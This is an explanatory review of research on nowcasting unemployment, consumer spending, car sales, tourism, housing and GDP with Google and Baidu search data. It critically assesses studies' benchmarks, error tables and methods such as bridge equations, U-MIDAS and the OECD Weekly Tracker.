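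Such large gains come mostly from the pandemic. Repeating the previous week's figure would have underestimated claims on 21 and 28 March by about 2.6 million and 2.9 million. Two errors of that size account for roughly two-fifths of the lag model's total squared error over nearly 300 weeks. The search models were not significantly more accurate than the lag model when claims were at their pre-crisis average, but their advantage grew as claims rose.

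The most important predictors also changed. In models fitted to data up to the end of 2019, the previous week's claims mattered most. Once the data included the pandemic, the estimate made on the Monday after the week ended gave almost no weight to past claims and relied mainly on the latest searches. Saturday's searches alone accounted for 73% of the total importance in the LASSO model. An analyst who had tested these search phrases only in calm years would probably have discarded them before they became useful.

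### Which searches help most

Across these studies, search data improve nowcasts most when claims or unemployment change suddenly. Searches about filing a claim also work better than less specific ones. In Borup and colleagues' models, phrases such as "how to file for unemployment" became important in the crisis, whereas the earlier models relied on a mix of terms that included "workers compensation".

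In a partial exception, Barreira and colleagues found that the plain word for unemployment consistently did better than phrases about benefits. Google returned no data for the benefit phrases in some weeks or months, especially in 2005, so they may have done worse because too few people searched for them. Combining several specific phrases into one query, as Tuhkuri did, is better than dropping them.

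A nowcast that closely matches claims can still misstate job losses, because the two are not the same. Cajner, Figura and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling Unemployment Claims with Job Losses*, found that the total number of initial claims filed up to mid-May 2020 was much larger than the fall in employment. Economists expected further job losses in May, but employers added jobs instead. Reliance on claims probably contributed to this error, one of the worst in forecasting that spring, and a perfect nowcast of claims would have led to the same mistake.

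Aaronson and colleagues fed their estimate of unemployment claims for March 2020 into a model of the whole economy. This raised the model's forecast of the unemployment rate for the first quarter of 2021 by 7.6 percentage points. The actual rate was about 6%. The estimate of claims was good, but the larger model treated a sudden shutdown like an ordinary recession, from which employment recovers slowly.

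In a follow-up, the Chicago Fed compared weekly claims with searches on the topic of unemployment from January 2022 to May 2023. Both fell sharply until October 2022, then rose and levelled off. The two still moved together after the pandemic, but a comparison of levels does not show that searches would have predicted claims better than the previous week's claims did.

### Later work on who searches and when

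People who rarely use the internet are missing from search data, which matters if they lose their jobs at different times from everyone else. In their review, Barreira and colleagues describe a French study in which searches improved unemployment forecasts more for young people than for other age groups. *Forecasting unemployment with Google Trends* (2023), by Mulero and García-Hiernaux, deals with age, gender and the digital divide. Their earlier paper, *Forecasting Spanish unemployment with Google Trends and dimension reduction techniques* (2021), condenses Google data into a few series instead of relying on a single search term. That approach suits Spain, where the choice of term may have spoiled the earlier test.

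*Real-time nowcasting the monthly unemployment rates with daily Google Trends data* (Costa, Silva and Galvão, 2024) uses daily search data to estimate monthly unemployment rates. Daily data are useful because an official rate may describe only part of a month. The American household survey, for example, asks about the week that includes the 12th, so searches on the 28th come after the period it measures.

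### The 2025 government shutdown

The US federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and suspended most of its economic statistics. For initial claims, forecasters had a better source than search data, because states kept counting applications and economists added up the state figures themselves.

Searches would also have been harder to interpret than usual, because federal employees on unpaid leave could apply for benefits under a separate programme that the headline figure for initial claims excludes. Their searches would have raised the index without raising the figure the model was meant to estimate.

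The Chicago Fed continued to publish unemployment rate estimates during the shutdown, using a model of 13 series that include the Google index. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had finished its September survey before the shutdown and published that month's rate on 20 November. It never carried out the October household survey, so there is no official rate to check the October estimates against. The September estimates can be checked, but this tests all 13 series together and does not isolate the Google index, and one month is too little to judge by.

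## Results for spending, housing and travel

People who lose a job usually search within days, while people buying a car or a house may search for months. Du and Hsieh argue that the value of search data depends on how far in advance people search and on whether a steady share of searchers go on to act. Both vary by product and can be determined only from data.

If the time between search and purchase matters, searches for a new film should help to estimate its takings over the next week or two. Searches for cars, holidays and houses should also help with later months, perhaps more than with the current month. Searches should add almost nothing to estimates for things that people buy without looking them up. Oil consumption fits this last prediction, with the smallest gain, 1.4%, in Du and Hsieh's table of widely cited studies.

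### Films, games and music

Goel and four colleagues at Yahoo studied three products that people look up shortly before they buy (*What Can Search Predict?*, Goel 2009). They used search volume to predict the opening-weekend takings of films, the first month's sales of video games and the rank of songs on the Billboard Hot 100, typically days or weeks ahead. Search volume had predictive power for all three, but models built from other public data often did better, and adding search volume to those models generally improved them only modestly.

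Du and Hsieh report that the gains in the paper that followed in 2010 ranged from 3.75% to 81%. Differences in the baselines may explain much of that range. A film's budget and the number of cinemas showing it are often known before it opens, and a sequel's sales can be predicted from its predecessor's, so searches add little. They may add more for a new game from an unknown maker, which has no such record. Goel thinks searches are most useful where a baseline is hard to build, since search data are cheap and cover almost any subject.

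In later work that Du and Hsieh review, Xiong and Bharadwaj used the pattern of searches before each video game's release to improve sales forecasts by 28–36%. People therefore search for games before they buy them. Map queries for cinemas, which people tend to make on the day they visit, helped estimate only that day's takings.

### Total consumer spending

Consumer spending includes everything from bread to cars, so an analyst needs a broad set of searches. Vosen and Schmidt (2011), in *Forecasting private consumption*, condensed Google's consumption-related categories into a few common factors and used them to predict spending in the United States. In almost all their tests, in sample and out of sample, this search indicator did better than the two best-known surveys of American consumers, the University of Michigan's sentiment index and the Conference Board's confidence index. Du and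 Hsieh list the gain as 21% for nowcasts and 35% for forecasts.

One would expect a larger gain for forecasts if people search before they spend. But the data end in 2009, so much of the sample falls in the recession, when past values are a poor guide to the months ahead.

Surveys are also a weak benchmark. The same two economists cite a real-time test by Croushore in which neither American survey was of significant value in forecasting spending. A search indicator can therefore beat both surveys without improving on a model that uses only past spending.

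Kholodilin, Podstawski and Siliverstovs (2010), in *Do Google Searches Help in Nowcasting Private Consumption?*, compared searches with surveys and financial variables for nowcasting monthly US spending, using the data available at each date. The search models were significantly more accurate than a model with one lag, while the survey and financial models were not. The result also held in a test that, like White's reality check, accounts for trying many models. However, the researchers could not rule out some of the survey and financial models as the best, so they did not show that searches were better than surveys.

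Germany publishes consumption figures quarterly, with a two-month delay. *A monthly consumption indicator for Germany based on Internet search query data*, by Schmidt and Vosen, nowcasts monthly spending growth from a year earlier. The researchers estimated monthly spending by splitting the quarterly figures using retail turnover. They averaged 52 downloads of data for 46 Google search categories, reduced them to three factors, and nowcast each month from February 2008 to June 2010 with data as they stood at the time. The table shows the mean squared errors.

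| Indicator added | Monthly, lags only | Monthly, lags, wages and interest rates | Quarterly, lags only | Quarterly, lags, wages and interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.55 | 2.98 | 0.84 | 1.15 |
| Consumer survey | 2.71 | 4.52 | 0.92 | 2.46 |
| Survey of retailers | 2.62 | 2.88 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| Google searches | 2.25 | 2.33 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The search model had the lowest error in every column, and the consumer survey made every model worse. The largest gain, from 1.15 to 0.72, overstates the value of the searches because wages and interest rates had already made that model less accurate. The best search model had an RMSE about 6% lower for months and 7% lower for quarters than the best model without searches, which used only lags. Schmidt and Vosen tested whether the differences between indicators were significant, but they did not test the gain over the lag model. The search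 model was significantly better than the consumer survey only when wages and interest rates were included, and it was never significantly better than the survey of retailers. Schmidt and Vosen also used the whole sample to decide on three factors, which a forecaster in 2008 could not have done.

Woo and Owen (2019), in *Forecasting private consumption with Google Trends data*, found that searches added information about US spending that surveys did not contain. Searches for news helped predict spending on durable goods, perhaps because people who read bad news about the economy put off buying a car.

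### Splitting spending by type

A thesis by Bantis provides the closest test of the timing argument. It divides American spending into durable goods such as cars and furniture, nondurable goods such as food and clothing, and services. Bantis forecast each of them up to nine months ahead with a range of methods, including LASSO and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. He compared the search-based forecasts with those from a simple regression on a few economic variables. He also compared them with forecasts from the same method using a large set of economic series instead of searches, so that only the data differed.

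| Spending | Gain over the simple regression | Gain over the same method with economic data |
|---|---|---|
| Durable goods | 15–40%, at 3, 6 and 9 months | up to 50%, at 3, 6 and 9 months |
| Nondurable goods | up to 20%, at 1 and 2 months | some, mostly at 6 and 9 months |
| Services | up to 30%, mostly at 9 months | up to 20%, mostly at 6 and 9 months |
| All spending | 15–20%, at 6 and 9 months | up to 20%, mostly at 6 and 9 months |

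The gains for durable goods appear from three months ahead, roughly as the argument predicts, since people plan these purchases. The short-term gain for nondurables largely disappears in the last column, so it came from the better method and not from the searches. This also fits the argument, because few people search for groceries.

The gains at six and nine months are harder to explain. Hardly anyone searches for a drink or a haircut nine months before paying for it, yet searches improved forecasts of spending on nondurables and services that far ahead. The searches may reflect how secure households feel, which affects spending long afterwards. Some of the gains may be luck, because the study compares its methods in 120 forecasting exercises and the ranges in the table describe the more successful ones.

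Spending on services fell 21% from a year earlier in April 2020, and annual growth in durable spending ranged from −19.5% to 53.4% during the pandemic. Most of Bantis's models, with or without search data, predicted spending equally badly in the first months. The searches that helped predict durable spending then shifted towards computers and gaming, so a list of terms chosen in 2019 would have missed much of the recovery.

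Researchers disagree about which methods work best during such a shock. Bantis found that methods which pick out a few predictors did well and that factor models, which use all of them, did poorly. Neault (2021), who also predicted consumer spending before and during the pandemic, found that methods using all the predictors did better once the pandemic began. Both found that Google data helped. An analyst should therefore test both kinds of method and not expect a ranking from calm years to last.

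*An Artificial Trend Index for Private Consumption Using Google Trends* (Tenorio, Alpiste and colleagues, 2025) extends the evidence to a poorer country. It uses neural networks and data from January 2007 to October 2024 to turn searches into a monthly indicator for Peru, where consumption figures arrive on average 45 days after the quarter ends. The search groups that significantly reduced the errors were food and tourism. Tourism is a natural candidate because people plan trips, but food is less obvious unless the searches are about restaurants or about prices, which worry Peruvian households most when money is short.

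### Cars and phones

Cars and phones are expensive, and buyers compare models before choosing one. Song and Coupé (2022), in *Predicting Chinese consumption series with Baidu*, collected monthly Baidu search counts for 470 terms about cars and 727 about phones, such as brands, models, "car insurance" and "phone cases". Interest in any one phone model fades quickly, so they added up the searches for all models in a series, such as Huawei's Mate phones. Baidu's counts can be added in this way, but Google's index cannot. Their baseline model used last month's sales, a trend and an effect for each month of the year.

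The models were trained on data from 2011 to 2017 and tested on 2018 and 2019. The table shows how much the search data reduced the RMSE of nowcasts from ordinary regressions. Negative numbers mean the error increased. Each range covers four versions of a model, which use the current month's searches plus those from zero to three earlier months.

| Search data added | Cars (%) | Phones (%) |
|---|---|---|
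| Total of all the terms | −11 to +3 | +4 to +8 |
| Principal components | −4 to +11 | +1 to +2 |
| Best single term | −15 to −12 | +5 to +13 |
| Best three terms | +3 to +11 | +7 to +14 |
| Average of the 16 models | −1 | +6 |

Song and Coupé emphasise reductions of more than 10% for both cars and phones, but these are the best results in each column, and the average is a fairer guide to what an analyst would have gained. Half of the 16 car models did worse than the baseline, and the average car model was slightly worse. All the phone models did better than the baseline.

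The results reverse when the data start in 2015, after Google had left the Chinese market. The best car nowcast improved on the ordinary regression baseline by 24%, while the best phone nowcast improved on it by only 1.5%. Song and Coupé report a 44% improvement for cars, but against a LASSO baseline that was less accurate than ordinary regression. Neither product has a stable result because there are so few test months.

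The forecasts give some support to the timing argument. The best ordinary regression reduced the error for cars by 15% in estimates made a month ahead, compared with 11% in estimates for the current month. For phones, the reduction was 12% a month ahead and 14% for the current month. Car buyers probably do search for longer than phone buyers, but the differences are small and come from comparing the best of many models.

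The largest gains were for total retail sales, the target with the loosest link to any search. Song and Coupé entered the names of Google's 1,132 categories into Baidu and obtained 982 usable series. The best nowcast had an error 42% below that of the LASSO baseline, and the best forecast for the month ahead had an error 52% below that of the ordinary forecast. This conflicts with the suggestion by Niesert and colleagues that searches are less reliable for subjects too general to match with specific terms.

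A weak baseline may explain part of the improvement. Total retail sales in China grew steadily with a strong seasonal pattern, and the baseline modelled them with a fixed curve and a single lag. If growth slows in a way that the curve cannot follow, almost any up-to-date series will help. A stronger baseline would apply last month's annual growth rate to last year's sales, but Song and Coupé did not include one. Their best nowcast still missed by about 2%.

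Google Trends data hardly improved any estimate for China, as expected, since people there need special software to reach Google. The official consumer confidence index barely improved nowcasts of either product, though it reduced the error of car forecasts by about 6%.

Results for cars elsewhere are mixed. In 2013, according to Song and Coupé, Carrière-Swallow and Labbé used Google data to improve nowcasts of car sales in Chile. Chileans make far fewer searches than Americans, so this result is weak evidence against Coupé's suggestion that search data help less in countries with fewer searches. Barreira and colleagues found that brand searches were of almost no help in south-western Europe.

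The choice of terms may account for some of the difference, since brand searches include many by existing owners. *Predicting Automotive Sales using Pre-Purchase Online Search Data* (2019) describes a way to separate the terms people use before buying from those they use afterwards, and keep only the former. In a test on one large manufacturer's sales from 2004 to 2019, this method improved out-of-sample accuracy by up to 5% compared with unsystematic use of the same search data. An earlier study by Du and his colleagues added searches for features such as fuel efficiency to searches for the cars themselves. Du and Hsieh report a gain of about 10.5%.

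### Holidays

Travellers have to book before they go, so searches for a destination should lead arrivals by weeks or months. Choi and Varian used this idea to estimate the number of visitors to Hong Kong from nine countries. Their model for each country used the previous month's arrivals, arrivals in the same month a year earlier, and searches in Google's Hong Kong travel category during the first two weeks of the month being estimated. The Hong Kong Tourism Board published its figures about a month late, so the estimates were available roughly six weeks earlier.

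The model explained an average of 73.3% of the variation in arrivals, excluding Japan, where it fitted badly. Choi and Varian do not say why, but it may be because many Japanese people searched on Yahoo in those years. The 73.3% is also an in-sample figure, and they give no equivalent for a model without searches. Arrivals follow the seasons closely, so the two lags may have accounted for most of the fit. The example shows how to build a tourism model but provides no evidence that searches make it more accurate.

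Later studies did test their models out of sample, and some report large gains. Yang and colleagues forecast visitor numbers for Hainan, an island province in southern China, with data from 2006 to 2013, and Du and Hsieh list the improvement as 37–80%. Baidu searches helped more than Google searches, presumably because most of the visitors were Chinese. Li and colleagues, who used only Baidu searches, improved their tourism forecasts by 22% with data from 2011 to 2015. For Beijing, Sun and colleagues found that the two search engines together worked better than either alone, which makes sense for a city with many foreign visitors.

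These gains are larger than those for spending or cars, perhaps because a traveller searches for a destination by name, well in advance, and usually for one trip. But most tourism studies cover only one or two destinations, and unsuccessful studies may have gone unpublished. Sampling noise also makes forecasts for small destinations less reliable, as it did for the Austrian cities that Cebrián and Domenech studied.

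The pandemic then changed the relationship between searching and travelling. Hong Kong closed its border to most visitors in March 2020. People could still search for its hotels or entry rules, but almost none of them could visit. The share of searchers who travelled had been steady enough to ignore for years, but it fell to nearly zero within weeks, so a model fitted to earlier years would have predicted too many visitors.

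The closures also distort estimates long after travel resumes, because the model uses lagged values. Suppose a country normally sends 100,000 visitors a month but sent only 1,000 in a month when the border was closed. If the model uses natural logarithms and the coefficient on the same month a year earlier is 0.3, the closed month lowers the log of the estimate a year later by 0.3 × log(100), or 1.38. The estimate is then about a quarter of what it should be, even if travel has fully recovered. An analyst can avoid this by using 2019 values for the closed months in the seasonal lag, but also has to check whether people still search for trips as they did before.

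### Homes

House buyers search for longer than other buyers. They look at areas and prices, view houses and arrange a loan, and the sale may close a month or two after they sign the contract. This month's searches should therefore predict next quarter's sales better than they predict this month's sales.

Wu and Brynjolfsson's study of US housing reports one of the largest gains in the literature. Du and Hsieh list a 76% improvement for home sales in the 2009 version, which used search data from 2007 to 2009. According to Song and Coupé, the version published in 2015 predicted both sales and prices, and its models did better than the experts of the National Association of Realtors, the estate agents' trade body.

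The 76% gain comes from the years when the American housing market collapsed. Beating the trade body's experts is not conclusive either, since estate agents have reasons to be optimistic about sales. A harder test would be a comparison with the number of contracts signed but not yet completed, which the same association publishes and which also runs a month or two ahead of completed sales. Du and Hsieh's 2023 table includes no other study of home sales, so the estimate rests on one country in one crash, and the gain is likely to be much smaller in a steady market.

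Mortgage applications may be a better target for a nowcast. The Mortgage Bankers Association publishes a weekly index of applications with a two-week lag, while data on searches for "mortgage rates" and "mortgage calculator" are available immediately. Du and Hsieh suggest using these searches to fill the gap. An analyst estimating home sales from applications would have to separate buyers from owners who are refinancing, because both groups make the same searches when interest rates fall but only buyers add to sales.

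## Results for GDP across countries

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, is harder to estimate from search data than unemployment or car sales. Statistical offices usually publish it quarterly, so Google's data, which begin in 2004, covered only 91 quarters by September 2026. GDP also includes much that people rarely search for, such as teaching in state schools.

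Forecasters also have monthly figures and surveys for many parts of GDP. In Germany, the ifo index, a survey of firms, comes out about a week before the end of the month it describes, while the first GDP figure takes six weeks. Search data are therefore available long before the GDP figure but hardly earlier than the survey.

### From weekly searches to a quarterly figure

A GDP regression has one row per quarter, while searches arrive every week. Many central banks handle such mismatches with a *bridge equation*, which takes three steps:

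1. Fit an equation that links GDP growth to the quarterly average of a monthly series.
2. Forecast the missing months of the current quarter from the series' own past.
3. Average the three months and put the result into the equation.

In an invented example, the fitted equation is

GDP growth (%) = 0.4 + 0.06 × average monthly change in the search index

The index rises by 6 points in April and falls by 3 in May. At the end of May, the analyst assumes that June's change will be half of May's, or −1.5. The average monthly change is then 0.5 and the estimate is 0.43%. The index actually falls by 12 points in June, which lowers the average to −3 and the estimate to 0.22%.

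The analyst can avoid forecasting the missing months by fitting a separate equation for each week of the quarter. The equation for week 9 uses average search volume over the first nine weeks and the official data published by then.

Another method, *unrestricted mixed data sampling* (U-MIDAS), gives each month its own coefficient:

GDP growth (%) = 0.4 + 0.03 × April + 0.02 × May + 0.01 × June

With the same data, the estimate is 0.40%, because June's fall now counts for less. Such weights make sense because a drop in the last month of a quarter mostly affects the next quarter's growth. If monthly output is 100 until May and 97 from June onwards, average output falls by 1% in the second quarter, to 99, and by a further 2% in the third, to 97. The analyst may therefore also want to include the previous quarter's months. The disadvantage of weighting each month separately is that 100 search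 categories require 300 coefficients.

### Before and after the first official data

In *When are Google data useful to nowcast GDP*, Ferrara and Simoni fit 13 weekly equations for the euro area, the United States and Germany. They use weekly search data that Google supplies to the European Central Bank, with 296 categories per country. For the euro area, they combine the categories of six countries, for a total of 1,776. Their official data are industrial production and one survey index. In the euro area, the first survey of the quarter arrives in week 5 and the first production figure in week 11.

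Before applying ridge regression, they add each category to a regression that already contains the official data, and keep the category only if its t-statistic is large. This should remove categories that merely repeat the survey.

No official data for the current quarter are available in its first four weeks, but estimates from searches alone are already almost as accurate as they ever become. In the euro area in 2014–2016, the RMSE of the search-only model was 0.30 percentage points in week 1 and 0.29 in week 13. Ferrara and Simoni conclude that searches are useful to a forecaster at the start of a quarter. But the error of a model that always estimated close to average growth would also change little over the quarter, and they do not compare the search-only model with one based only on past GDP for those first weeks.

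Once official data arrive, the results depend on the period. The table gives the RMSE in week 9, in percentage points of quarterly growth. The figures with searches use screening in the first two periods but not in 2008–2009.

| Area and period | Official data only | Searches only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area, 2014–2016 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| United States, 2014–2016 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
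| Germany, 2014–2016 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Euro area, 2017–2018 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| United States, 2017–2018 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Germany, 2017–2018 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Euro area, 2008–2009 | 1.42 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| United States, 2008–2009 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.21 |
| Germany, 2008–2009 | 2.07 | 1.98 | 2.29 |

In the calm years 2014–2016, adding searches reduced the week 9 error by 13% in the euro area and 5% in the United States. By week 13, when the last survey was out, the official data alone were slightly better in both. In 2017–2018, when growth slowed unexpectedly, adding searches reduced the week 9 error by 44% to 71%.

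The larger gains are probably partly due to a weak baseline. The baseline's error should shrink as new data arrive, but in Germany in 2017–2018 it rose from 0.36 in week 11 to 0.64 in week 13, when the final survey came out. The baseline also omits the previous quarter's growth, except in the check with vintages. The test periods are also short, at nine, eight and six quarters. The choice of official data seems reasonable, though. For the euro area, Ferrara and Simoni tried 22 official series instead of the two, and the larger set generally did not help in the calm period.

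In the 2008–2009 recession, searches alone, without screening, gave the most accurate estimates in most weeks. The United States was a partial exception, as official data alone did better in week 5 (0.84 against 0.97) and much better in week 13 (0.78 against 1.22). Ferrara and Simoni conclude that forecasters should not screen categories during a recession. But their data start in 2005, so the first recession estimates rest on about 11 quarters, far too few to choose reliably among 296 categories, let alone 1,776. Screening may have failed because of the short sample rather than the recession.

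In *Nowcasting growth using Google Trends data*, Kohns and Bhattacharjee also found that searches improved nowcasts of US growth early in the quarter, before the official data came out. They combined monthly search terms with the usual monthly economic data in a U-MIDAS regression. The most important terms reflected economic anxiety and changes in wealth.

Kohns and Bhattacharjee also report accuracy gains of up to 40% over Scott and Varian's original model. This figure measures the improvement in method, not the value of searches. Scott and Varian's model lets the slope of the trend drift, which makes sense for a series such as the level of retail sales but would let GDP growth drift without limit. As part of their changes, Kohns and Bhattacharjee let the model switch this drift off, depending on the data.

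### Searches alongside surveys or instead of them

Central banks often forecast GDP by splitting it into parts. *Google data in bridge equation models for German GDP* (Götz and Knetsch, 2017) uses a simplified version of the Bundesbank's forecasting model, which estimates 15 components and adds them up according to their share of GDP. Eight components have a related monthly series, such as industrial production for manufacturing. Industrial production figures come out five weeks after the month ends, so the model uses the ifo survey to forecast the missing months. The model estimates the other seven components, mostly services, directly from surveys.

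Götz and Knetsch tried 200 Google categories in this model, selecting them in several ways. To prevent implausible matches, for each component they considered only categories from groups that seemed relevant to it. They then compared three versions that used searches with the model without them, on data from mid-2013 to 2016.

| Use of searches | Result for GDP |
|---|---|
| In all equations, alongside surveys | No selection method was consistently better |
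| Only in equations for monthly series, alongside surveys | Mostly slight gains at best; partial least squares did better, except one and three weeks before the end of the quarter |
| Only in equations for monthly series, instead of surveys | Gains averaging about 20% and reaching 46% for estimates made at least five weeks before the end of the quarter; sometimes much worse one and three weeks before the end; smaller gains once the quarter was over |

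A model with searches alone beat one that also included surveys. Searches and surveys appear to explain much the same movements in GDP, so including both adds coefficients to estimate but little information. Surveys were most useful in the last weeks of the quarter, when they still provided information that searches lacked.

The ranking changed when Götz and Knetsch tested the model on 2010–2016. Adding searches to the surveys now reduced the error by 3–18% with the best method. Replacing the surveys with searches brought smaller gains and mostly made estimates worse after the quarter ended. Götz and Knetsch think that searches have become more informative as more people use the internet. The evidence is thin, since the shorter test covers only about 14 quarters, all calm.

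When the researchers fitted the model to only the latest six years, replacing surveys with searches improved the estimates by up to 55%, but adding searches to surveys mostly made the estimates worse. They still do not recommend dropping surveys, which have a longer history and a known method.

Most of the improvement came from manufacturing, the largest component. Construction estimates were clearly better with surveys. This is surprising because households search for builders more often than for factories. It suggests that searches picked up the general state of the economy rather than demand for particular products.

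### One model for 46 economies

A single country has too few quarters of data for a flexible model, but pooling 46 countries with 60 quarters each provides 2,760 observations. *Tracking activity in real time with Google Trends* (Woloszko, 2020) describes the OECD's Weekly Tracker, which uses data from all 46 economies to train one neural network to relate searches to GDP growth.

Google's categories make this possible because they group searches across languages. "Autos & Vehicles" contains "voitures" as well as "car", according to the OECD's description of the method. The OECD's *Can Google Trends be used to track economic activity in real time?* (2020) lists inputs for many parts of the economy, including household appliances for consumption, "recruitment" for the labour market, "maritime transport" for industry and "food bank" for poverty. The Tracker also uses topics, of which "bankruptcies",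 "economic crisis", "investment", "luggage" and "mortgage" had notable predictive power. Before fitting the model, Woloszko removed the downward drift that all the series share.

According to VoxEU's *Tracking GDP using Google Trends and machine learning*, Woloszko first fits the Tracker's network to quarterly searches and quarterly GDP growth. He then feeds weekly searches into the same network to estimate how much higher or lower output is than in the same week a year earlier.

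This assumes that a relation estimated on quarterly data also holds for weekly data, which nobody can check directly because there is no official weekly GDP. One reason for doubt is that a quarterly average smooths out most of the noise in its 13 weekly values. If the noise is independent from week to week, it is about 3.6 times as large in a single weekly value as in the quarterly average. Another is that the network is non-linear, so the weekly estimates need not average to the quarterly one.

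In an invented example, growth is 2% when the search index is at its normal level. It falls by 0.1 percentage points for each of the first 20 points that the index drops, and by 0.2 percentage points for each point after that. If the index is normal for half the quarter and 40 points lower for the other half, the weekly estimates are 2% and −4%, which average −1%. The quarter's average index is 20 points below normal, which gives an estimate of 0%. Averaging the weekly estimates would therefore show a contraction that the quarterly model did not estimate.

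In simulations with past data, the Tracker did better than a model based only on past GDP growth. Macro Hive's *Can Google Trends accurately forecast GDP growth?* reports that the Tracker captured 60% of the fall in output in the second quarter of 2020, on average across countries. Past GDP could not have predicted this collapse. The Tracker still underestimated it, as did models of benefit claims fitted mostly to data from ordinary times.

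The Tracker is no longer a current source. Its data end on 23 April 2023, according to Alphacast's *Tracker of Economic Activity*. In 2024, the OECD stated on its *Weekly Tracker of GDP growth* page that it was revising the data, software and methods to suit the economy after the pandemic, and would publish no new figures during the review.

### Five countries, 480 models each

In a study for the Bank of Finland published in September 2025, Heikkinen and Heimonen nowcast quarterly GDP growth in Finland, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used monthly searches from January 2004 to October 2021, sorted into the same 16 groups as in their work on consumer confidence. They fitted each model to the first 12 quarters, estimated growth in the next quarter, added that quarter to the data and repeated the process, which gives about 59 test quarters.

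For every group they tried five methods (principal components, partial least squares, ridge, LASSO and the elastic net), two ways of converting monthly data to quarterly, and three sets of predictors: searches alone, searches with last quarter's growth, and searches with both last quarter's growth and consumer confidence. This makes 480 search models per country.

The table shows the RMSE in percentage points. Most of the ridge, LASSO and elastic-net results cluster around the value in the fourth column.

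| Country | Last quarter's growth | Consumer confidence | Typical shrinkage model | Best search model | Searches in the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1.922 | 1.507 | 1.655 | 1.484 | Investing |
| Germany | 2.786 | 2.031 | 2.053 | 2.006 | Sports |
| Japan | 2.093 | 1.700 | 1.748 | 1.653 | Investing |
| United Kingdom | 9.169 | 3.576 | 3.590 | 3.405 | Business |
| United States | 2.619 | 1.660 | 1.672 | 1.573 | News |

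The best American search model reduced the error by 40% compared with a forecast based on last quarter's growth, and by 5% compared with one based on consumer confidence. In the other countries, the reduction compared with the confidence forecast was between 1% and 5%. The best Finnish model used confidence as well as searches.

The lag model is a poor benchmark because the pandemic distorted its estimates. British output fell by about 2.5% in the first quarter of 2020 and by about a fifth in the second. Refitted to include those quarters, a lag model predicts that a fall will be followed by a much larger one. It would therefore have predicted a fall of nearly a half for the third quarter, when output rose by about 17%. A miss of 65 points alone would produce an RMSE of 8.5 over 59 quarters, so that quarter probably accounts for most of the lag model's RMSE of 9.169.

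The fourth column suggests that average past growth is a better standard than the lag model. In the United States, shrinkage models mostly had an RMSE of 1.672 or 1.673, even though they used very different searches and only some included last quarter's growth. Their penalties had probably reduced nearly all the coefficients to about zero, leaving the average of past growth as the estimate. Heikkinen and Heimonen confirm that their shrinkage nowcasts barely move. Repeating average growth would therefore have beaten the lag model in all five countries. The best search models improved on average growth by amounts ranging from 2% in Germany to 10% in Finland.

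Even these gains are probably too large, since Heikkinen and Heimonen picked the best models after seeing all the errors. Of the 160 models for the United States that used searches alone, 14 did better than consumer confidence, and ten of those used news or investing searches. The appendix prints identical errors for the American models with and without confidence, so one of the two tables was probably copied by mistake.

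Germany's best model uses sports searches and is the hardest to justify. These searches rise for World Cups and Olympic Games, which have little to do with German output. They may have helped in 2020, when sports events stopped at the same time as much of the economy, but that link would not help in an ordinary recession. The gain over confidence was also only 1.2%.

Japan's result has a more plausible explanation. In a regression on the full sample, "Grants & Financial Assistance" was the only investing category with a statistically significant coefficient. A ten-point rise in these searches was associated with growth about one percentage point lower. These searches rose sharply during the pandemic as households and firms sought support. Because the pandemic dominates the sample, the regression doesn't show that the link would hold in another downturn.

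Heikkinen and Heimonen then tested their best models on "normal times", from the third quarter of 2009 to the first quarter of 2020.

| Country | Last quarter's growth | Search model |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 5.447 | 5.141 |
| Germany | 4.454 | 4.497 |
| Japan | 6.246 | 5.764 |
| United Kingdom | 3.759 | 3.774 |
| United States | 5.549 | 3.056 |

The lag model did slightly better in Germany and the United Kingdom, and the search model did better in the other three countries. Nearly all the errors are larger than in the full sample, although this period leaves out both crises. Increases this large are impossible if the forecasts and units are the same, because removing 16 of 59 quarters can raise an RMSE by at most 17%, even if every forecast in the removed quarters was perfect. The American lag model's RMSE could therefore have risen to at most 3.07, but the reported value is 5.549.

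The errors themselves are also not believable. Quarterly growth in these countries stayed within about three points of zero during those years, so estimating zero growth every quarter would have given an RMSE well below 3. Heikkinen and Heimonen may have refitted the models to the shorter period or expressed growth on another scale, but the paper does not explain the difference. Until someone reruns the test, the table is weak evidence that search data help in calm times, even in the United States, where the gap is widest.

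Several variations for the United States did not beat the best search model. A factor model updated with the Kalman filter reached an RMSE of 1.643. Adding an index of economic policy uncertainty gave an RMSE of 1.929 at best. Correcting the search data for their shared downward drift made little difference.

The same study nowcasts monthly private consumption in the United States from October 2016 to October 2021, using one week of searches per month. Real estate searches (RMSE 2.600) and news searches (2.616) gave the best results. Shopping searches combined by partial least squares did worst (3.677), although they are the most obvious choice. The paper reports no lag model for consumption, so these errors don't show whether adding searches improves on a prediction from last month's figure alone. All the models missed the collapse in spring 2020, and the real estate model followed actual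 spending with a delay.

### Countries with slow or sparse statistics

Search data should be most valuable where official figures are late, because any early estimate is then an improvement. *A Machine Learning Approach to Constructing Weekly GDP Tracker Using Google Trends* (2023) applies a method like the OECD's to the Philippines, using both categories and topics. Its tracker had a lower RMSE than autoregressive models on both the fitting and test data. However, autoregressive models are easy to beat if the test data include 2020, as the British figures show, so the comparison needs some care. The study of consumption in Peru also suggests that search data are useful.

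GDP is harder to nowcast in a country that publishes only annual figures, because the 22 figures from 2004 to 2025 are too few to fit even a small set of queries. An analyst could use a relationship estimated from countries with quarterly data, as the Tracker does when it pools economies. But the Tracker's economies are mostly members of the OECD or the G20, and a relationship estimated there may not hold where fewer people are online.

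The main risk is a change in who is searching. Suppose internet users in a poor country were once mainly office workers in the capital, and then millions of young people get their first smartphones. They search for music and football, so the share of searches for mortgages or business loans falls even if the economy is booming. A model fitted in a country where nearly everyone has been online for years would estimate a slump. Subtracting the trend that many search terms share only partly solves the problem, because the new users change the mix of searches as well as the total.

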